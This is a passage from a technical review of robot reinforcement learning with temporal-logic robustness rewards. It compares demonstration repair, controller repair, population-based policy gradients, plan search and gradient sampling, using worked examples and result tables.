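Suppose the repairs in the two-route example require a margin, so they all go from 0 to −7. For a learner that has settled at 4, the proximity potential is exp(−4), or about 0.02, and it rises with every step left until it reaches 1 at position 0. An algorithm that learns from single steps would be rewarded for turning back, but the potential is constant from 0 to −7 and gives no further help. The full return still has its local maximum at 4, since potential-based shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies.

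If the repairs don't require a margin, they end at 4, and the potential draws the learner to the poor route. If some repairs go left and others go right, their pooled positions make both routes equally attractive. Repair can therefore show the learner a route it has missed only if a demonstration came close to that route or the repair had to meet a condition that the poor route can't.

The framework's repairs minimise only the distance from the original trajectory, so their paths will tend to touch the edges of obstacles. The proximity potential is then highest at the edge, and is the same 10 centimetres inside the obstacle as 10 centimetres outside. Only the robustness reward can push the learner towards a safer distance.

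The navigation experiments could not have tested whether repair reveals a route the learner missed. The goals and obstacles moved in every episode, so positions from 50 old layouts did not mark a route through the current one. Puranic and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired position from one layout may conflict with another. Both learners also reached their goals every time, so neither was stuck short of the goal. Puranic and colleagues report no robustness values, so we can't tell whether either was stuck at a thin margin.

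### Using the trees without demonstrations

A tree can also guide a learner that has no demonstrations. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, who describe the repair framework as complementary to theirs, turn each subtree into a practice task. The learner masters the leaves first and moves up to the full tree. On their task of reaching a target among hazards, the full method succeeded in 64% of episodes, while the plain robustness reward never succeeded. The full method also penalises every step spent too close to a hazard, so the practice tasks may not explain all of the improvement. Learning to reach the target before having to avoid hazards may prevent the two requirements from blocking each other early in training.

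*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) rewards the learner each time it completes a node of the tree. The paper tests this on grid mazes where an agent has to find keys, move obstacles and unlock doors. Ordinary proximal policy optimization failed on the hardest mazes, while the tree-based rewards led to successful policies. However, the tree's leaves only record whether a formula holds, so a larger margin does not increase the reward. When the agent violates a leaf, it receives a penalty of 1% of the reward for completing that leaf, and the leaf resets. The agent can therefore still complete the tree after breaking an "always" requirement.

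### Repairing the controller instead

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, repair the trained policy itself. Their method, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), changes the weights of a neural network so that it succeeds from more starting states, without breaking what already works:

1. **Divide the starting states into small regions.** A verifier proves that some regions always lead to success, and ISAR protects these. It also samples 100 starts in every region to find failures.
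2. **Pick a failed region.** ISAR begins with the one that has the highest average robustness.
3. **Add random noise to the weights.** The score of the new network is the average robustness of the failed starts plus the average logarithm of the robustness of the protected ones. The logarithm drops steeply as a protected margin approaches zero.
4. **Accept or reject the change.** ISAR uses the same rule as TGPO's search for schedules, except that it tolerates fewer losses as the repair goes on. It always rejects a change that makes any protected sample fail.

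(The acceptance rule printed in the paper has the wrong sign, so taken literally it would accept every fall in the score.)

Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on two simulated systems. An underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and a car in a valley had to reach the top of a hill within 110 seconds. They also ran a version without protection and one that followed the gradient of a smoothed robustness. The table shows how many failed regions each method repaired and how many verified regions it broke:

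| Method | Vehicle: repaired, of 896 | Vehicle: broken, of 141 | Car: repaired, of 523 | Car: broken, of 366 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAR | 730 (81.4%) | 0 | 123 (23.5%) | 0 |
| Without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 9 | 189 (36.1%) | 29 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The underwater vehicle resembles a policy stuck near zero robustness. In its failed regions, the worst sampled start scored only −0.24 on average, so the vehicle barely crossed a limit. Better behaviour was possible, since ISAR raised the average worst-case robustness over all regions from 1.49 to 4.51. That average cannot exceed about 7, because the vehicle starts between 2 and 12 metres from the nearer limit.

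Lu and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent was trapped in a local optimum. But their version rejected any step that made a protected start fail, and on the underwater vehicle it rejected every step it tried for this reason. The protection rule may have stopped it even where the gradient pointed to a better policy. Running gradient ascent without the rule would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but they did not do this.

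For the car, a small margin is close to the best possible. The track ends 0.15 beyond the goal, so robustness cannot exceed 0.15, and it averaged 0.14 in regions where the car already succeeded. The failed starts are harder because the car often has to back up the opposite hill to gain speed. Backing up does not raise robustness at first, since "eventually" counts only the furthest point the car reaches on the right.

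Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues later retrained the same controllers with reinforcement learning on robustness rewards in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (2025). On the car, proximal policy optimization repaired only 6.5% of the failed regions. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages varied actions, repaired 23.9%, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration helped it avoid local optima. However, after soft actor-critic retraining, the verifier could no longer prove safe 89.1% of the regions it had previously proved safe. On the underwater vehicle, soft actor-critic changed almost nothing, while proximal policy optimization repaired 69.5%.

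## Can a wider search find better policies?

Soft actor-critic repaired more of the car's failed regions than proximal policy optimization did. It varies the actions of a single policy. A learner can also search more widely by training many policies at once, some of which may find a route that the others miss.

Suppose the robot with two routes follows a simple policy of travelling from 0 to a point p and staying there. Training moves p in small steps in the direction that raises robustness. If p starts above 0, it ends at 4, where robustness is 0. If it starts below −2, it ends at −7, where robustness is 1. Between −2 and 0 robustness is flat, so p doesn't move. The starting point determines where p ends up, and more training doesn't change that.

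The simplest remedy is to train several policies from different random starting points and keep the best. If the starting points are spread evenly from −7 to 5, five in twelve lead to the left-hand route, so ten separate runs have only about a 0.5% chance of all missing it. But if only one starting point in a hundred leads to the better route, even 64 runs have just a 47% chance of including one that does.

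### How STL-SVPG trains a population

In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) train 64 policies that influence one another. Their method, STL-SVPG, applies an earlier algorithm to smoothed robustness. Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017) introduced that algorithm in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*. Each round of training has four steps:

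1. **Run trials.** Every policy controls the simulated robot several times from random starting conditions.
2. **Differentiate.** The simulator is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the rest of the trial, and therefore its log-sum-exp robustness.
3. **Find a direction for each policy.** The program combines these results with the effect of the policy's weights on its actions. This gives a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights.
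4. **Update all the policies together.**

The gradient is approximate because the third step treats the recorded observations as fixed, even though changing the policy would change what the robot observes.

If θᵢ stands for the weights of policy i, the update is:

change in θᵢ = (ε/N) × the sum over all j of [ K(θⱼ, θᵢ) gⱼ/α + ∇ⱼK(θⱼ, θᵢ) ]

- **N** is the number of policies and **ε** is the step size.
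- **gⱼ** is the gradient of policy j's expected smoothed robustness.
- **K(θⱼ, θᵢ)** measures how similar two policies are. It is 1 if they act identically and approaches 0 as they diverge. STL-SVPG calculates it as exp(−‖uⱼ − uᵢ‖²/h), where uᵢ lists the actions that policy i chooses for a shared set of observations, and h sets how quickly similarity fades.
- **K(θⱼ, θᵢ) gⱼ/α** is the attraction. Each policy follows its own gradient and those of similar policies.
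- **∇ⱼK(θⱼ, θᵢ)** is the repulsion. It is the direction in which policy j would have to change to become more like policy i. Adding it to θᵢ moves policy i the same way, and so away from policy j.
- **α**, the temperature, sets the balance. A higher α weakens the attraction relative to the repulsion.

Attraction moves each policy towards higher scores nearby, not towards the best policy in the population. A policy at 4 is almost unaffected by one at −7, because their similarity is close to zero. The policy at 4 can leave only if the repulsion is strong enough.

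Suppose 63 of the simple policies have settled around 4, evenly on both sides, so that their gradients cancel. The last one is a distance D to the left. Let α = 1 and K = exp(−D²/4). Leaving out the common factor ε/N, the last policy's own gradient pulls it right with a strength of 1 as long as p is above 0. The others push it left with a total strength of 63 × (D/2) × exp(−D²/4):

| Position p | Pull to the right | Push to the left |
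|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 23.2 |
| just above 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| just above −2 | 0 | 0.02 |

The policy moves left past 0, drifts across the flat stretch and then climbs to −7. With only one neighbour at 4 instead of 63, the push would never exceed 0.43, and the policy would stay near 4. If h is chosen so that K = exp(−D²), the push from all 63 fades sooner, and the policy stops at about 1.6, where its score is −2.4. In a real population the other 63 would also spread out, which lowers their scores. The lower scores do little harm, because Zheng and colleagues select one policy at the end by testing the population on separate cases.

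### Results on six robot tasks

Zheng and colleagues tested STL-SVPG on a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone, and a simulated Panda robot arm. In Unlock, the drone must visit regions in order and on time. In Pillar Pull, it must knock away two of five pillars. In Random Cue, a signal picks one of two regions, and the robot must stay out of that region for a second, then stay inside it for half a second. In Ping-pong, it must hit an incoming ball into a target.

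They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. These three learned from dense rewards that the researchers developed with Codex, an AI coding tool. The table shows average success over six random seeds, with 1,000 starting conditions per seed:

| Task | STL-SVPG, 64 policies | STL-SVPG, one policy | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
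|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, Unlock | 87.67% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Drone, Random Cue | 71.93% | 68.63% | 13.98% | 19.53% | 74.33% |
| Drone, Ping-pong | 11.30% | 4.03% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drone, Pillar Pull | 5.35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.78% |
| Arm, Random Cue | 99.98% | 93.22% | 83.33% | 25.00% | 96.72% |
| Arm, Ping-pong | 35.78% | 7.78% | 0% | 6.70% | 0.32% |

STL-SVPG had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but it still failed about 89% of the time on the drone's Ping-pong task and 95% on Pillar Pull. Its Unlock result also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

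PPO and SAC ran as many simulation steps as the whole population, so a shortage of data doesn't explain their results, though they did not use gradients from the simulator. TD-MPC2 had the same computing time but took fewer steps. Results can also vary widely between runs. On the arm's Random Cue task, PPO's average and its standard deviation of 40.82 points imply that five of its six runs always succeeded and one never did.

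Zheng and colleagues also ran the 64-policy optimiser on a dense reward instead of robustness. Success on Unlock fell to 45.17%, with a standard deviation of 33 points, and success on the drone's Ping-pong task fell to zero. On Random Cue it fell only from 71.93% to 66.07%, which could be chance. When they estimated the gradient of the dense reward from small trial changes instead of differentiating the simulator, success never exceeded 0.47%. The robustness objective therefore helped on Unlock. The simulator's gradients helped too, since PPO and SAC failed on that task with dense rewards.

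### Interacting policies or more attempts?

The full population used 64 times as many trials as the one-policy version, because each of its 64 policies got as many trials as the single policy. It also had 64 candidates to choose from at the end, as 64 separate runs would have. If a lone policy had a 5% chance of learning Unlock, six runs would all fail 74% of the time, which fits the 0% in the table, but 64 separate runs would include at least one success 96% of the time. Zheng and colleagues did not train 64 policies without attraction and repulsion, so their results don't show whether these interactions helped.

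Liu and colleagues did make this comparison in 2017, using ordinary rewards rather than robustness. They trained 16 interacting policies, 16 separate ones, and a single policy that received all the data. The table shows the best return for two policy-gradient algorithms on two balancing tasks, where higher is better:

| Algorithm and task | One policy, all the data | 16 separate policies | 16 interacting policies |
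|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage actor-critic, cart-pole swing-up | 309 | 420 | 437 |
| Advantage actor-critic, double pendulum | −939 | −257 | −245 |
| REINFORCE, cart-pole swing-up | 233 | 391 | 427 |
| REINFORCE, double pendulum | −892 | −797 | −320 |

Giving one policy 16 times the data worked worst every time. In three of the four comparisons, separate policies achieved 82–98% of the improvement that interacting policies did. Interaction made a large difference to the final return only in the last row, but it sped up learning in every row. Interacting policies took 31–74% as long as separate ones to come close to their best return.

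Liu and colleagues also found that a temperature of 10 worked best among the values they tried. At 100, the repulsion kept the policies from settling on good behaviour, and near zero, they behaved like separate policies.

### Keeping two routes open

Zheng and colleagues ran one experiment that resembles the two-route example. The drone could fly to region A and then C, or to B and then D. In all six training runs, the final population contained policies for both routes, averaging 34 for the first and 30 for the second. The policy they selected succeeded in 99.65% of tests.

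So a population can cover two routes at once. But both routes in this test led to reliable success, so the test doesn't show that a population can find a wide-margin route after most of its policies have settled on a narrow one. A set of separate policies might also have split between the two routes. Zheng and colleagues report success rates but not robustness values, so their results don't show how much margin the successful policies had.

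They also tried two tasks on a real drone, with newly trained policies. The drone completed Random Cue in 37 of 60 trials. In 60 trials of Ping-pong, it touched the ball 20 times, struck it properly 4 times and completed the task once. A second ball reached the target, but the drone crashed after hitting it. Most of the drop in success came before the move to hardware. Simulated success had already fallen from 11.30% to 0.78% on this version of the task, because the drone carried a protective cage and the ball had to enter the target from above.

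### Other ways to change the search

Two other methods search for plans instead of policies, and a third changes how the gradient is calculated. *STL-SVPIO* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) applies attraction and repulsion to plans. Kapoor and colleagues search for plans by evolution, using a learned model. *Scaling Learning-based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks by Controller Network Dropout* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2024) trains one policy but passes its gradient through only a sample of the time steps.

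| Method | Searches over | Needs | Can it find a separate route? | Does it address weak gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-SVPG | 64 policies | Differentiable simulator | Yes, if the policies spread widely enough | Not directly |
| STL-SVPIO | 10 plans from one starting state | Differentiable simulator | Yes, if the plans spread widely enough | Not directly |
| Evolutionary planning | Plans, again at every step | Data to train a model | Only within its planning horizon | Yes, by not using gradients |
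| Gradient sampling | One policy | Differentiable model | No | Yes |

The need for a differentiable simulator is hard to meet. Contact forces change abruptly, so some simulators only approximate the gradient when the robot touches something. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, a method that trained a single policy by differentiating robustness did well on a robot arm and much worse on a quadrotor, and it failed on the four-legged robot. They suspect that the simulator's gradients did not match the robot's real dynamics.

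### Populations of plans

STL-SVPIO starts with ten random sequences of actions and updates them with the same kind of formula as STL-SVPG. It then returns the sequence with the highest robustness. (The printed pseudocode has a minus sign in the attraction, which would lower robustness, but the derivation has the correct sign.)

In a simple test, a point had to reach a square while avoiding a round obstacle. Following the gradient from a single plan gave a robustness of −0.068 after 200 updates, while STL-SVPIO reached 0.108 after 20. A sampling method with hand-written distance costs barely satisfied the task, scoring 0.005, although a mixed-integer program found a plan that scored 0.495. However, that sampling method was not trying to maximise robustness. STL-SVPIO's plan had only about a fifth of the available margin, possibly because it stopped so early.

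Zheng, Zang and colleagues then tried four harder tasks, with 100 random seeds for each method except the mixed-integer program. In one task, a point had 600 steps to reach several goals in a field of obstacles. In another, several robots had to pass through a narrow corridor one at a time. STL-SVPIO succeeded on all four tasks, while single-plan gradient ascent failed on the obstacle field and the corridor. The mixed-integer program ran out of time on the obstacle field after 10 hours. In the corridor, its plan violated the original formula because it used a linear approximation of distance. The researchers tried 100 to 400 settings per method and reported the best, so the results don't show how well each method works without tuning.

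STL-SVPIO took longer to plan for more complex robots. It needed about 10 minutes each for a reaching task with the Panda arm, which scored a robustness of 0.029, and a backflip by a simulated two-legged runner, which scored 0.168. The size of the arm's goal regions limits its score, so 0.029 could be close to the maximum.

A fixed plan is also a poor substitute for a policy when conditions vary. Hashemi and colleagues trained both on a task with random disturbances. The plan satisfied the formula in 5.4% of trials, while the neural policy, which can respond when the robot drifts off course, satisfied it in 94.4%.

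### Evolution with a learned model

Kapoor and colleagues reduce this problem by planning again at every step. They first record 400 to 2,000 trajectories of random actions and train a neural network to predict how the system moves. At each step, the planner samples many action sequences, uses the network to predict where each one leads, and scores the predictions with exact robustness. It then draws new samples closer to the best ones. After a few rounds, it carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

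Their Mountain Car experiment, which places the car in a valley, shows that such a search can get past the stretch where backing up doesn't yet raise robustness. With 1,000 samples per round and a horizon of 50 steps, the planner reached the top with an average robustness of 0.047 over 30 runs (standard deviation 0.001).

In their other experiments, the planner looked ahead as few as 2 steps. A planner with a short horizon can miss the better route. Suppose the robot with two routes can move up to 1 unit per step. A planner that looks five steps ahead will send the robot right, where it can reach 4 and score 0, because on the left it can get only as far as −5, for a score of −1. Looking seven steps ahead would be enough to find that the robot can reach −7 and score 1.

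Even then, the samples may not include the better route. If the planner draws 1,000 seven-step plans, with each step chosen at random between −1 and 1, about 24 end beyond 3 on the right and score above −1. On average, only 0.2 per 1,000 go far enough left to score that well, so the next round of samples will probably concentrate on the right. A larger sample or bolder initial plans would help, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with the horizon.

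### Gradients over a thousand steps

Hashemi and colleagues address a different difficulty, which is that the gradient can shrink or grow too much over many steps. A policy's weights affect every action, so the gradient has to pass through the policy and the robot's motion at every step. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.99, only about 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps, while a factor of 1.01 makes it about 21,000 times larger.

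One method picks a few time steps at random, along with the critical time, when the predicate that determines the robustness takes its value. It treats the actions at all other steps as fixed numbers, so the gradient passes through the policy only at the chosen steps and involves fewer repeated multiplications. The learner repeats this with new random steps and accumulates the results.

Updating the policy to improve only the critical predicate can lower robustness, because the update may make another predicate critical. In one of the paper's examples, a single update would lower robustness from 8.09 to −6.15. When an update fails to raise robustness, the algorithm keeps halving the step size, and if that doesn't help, it switches to a smoothed robustness that depends on every predicate.

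They tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The course grew in proportion to the time allowed:

| Steps in the task | Ordinary gradient ascent | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | solved in 34 updates | solved in 6 updates |
| 100 | solved in 152 updates | solved in 204 updates |
| 500 | failed, best robustness −1.59 | solved in 2,569 updates |
| 1,000 | failed, best robustness −11.49 | solved in 812 updates |

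Random time steps alone were not enough at 1,000 steps. Training also failed without the critical time on a 1,500-step drone landing. The two failures in the table ended with robustness well below zero, so they are examples of learning that stalled on a long task rather than learning that got stuck at zero robustness.

Gradient sampling doesn't help a policy switch routes. In the two-route example, the policy would still follow the score up to 4. Hashemi and colleagues can add a reward for following a path the designer draws in advance. This could direct the robot left, but the designer would be choosing the route, as with a tube.

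For the drone landing and another drone task, the algorithm was set to stop once robustness rose above zero. A policy trained this way may satisfy its formula by only a small margin.
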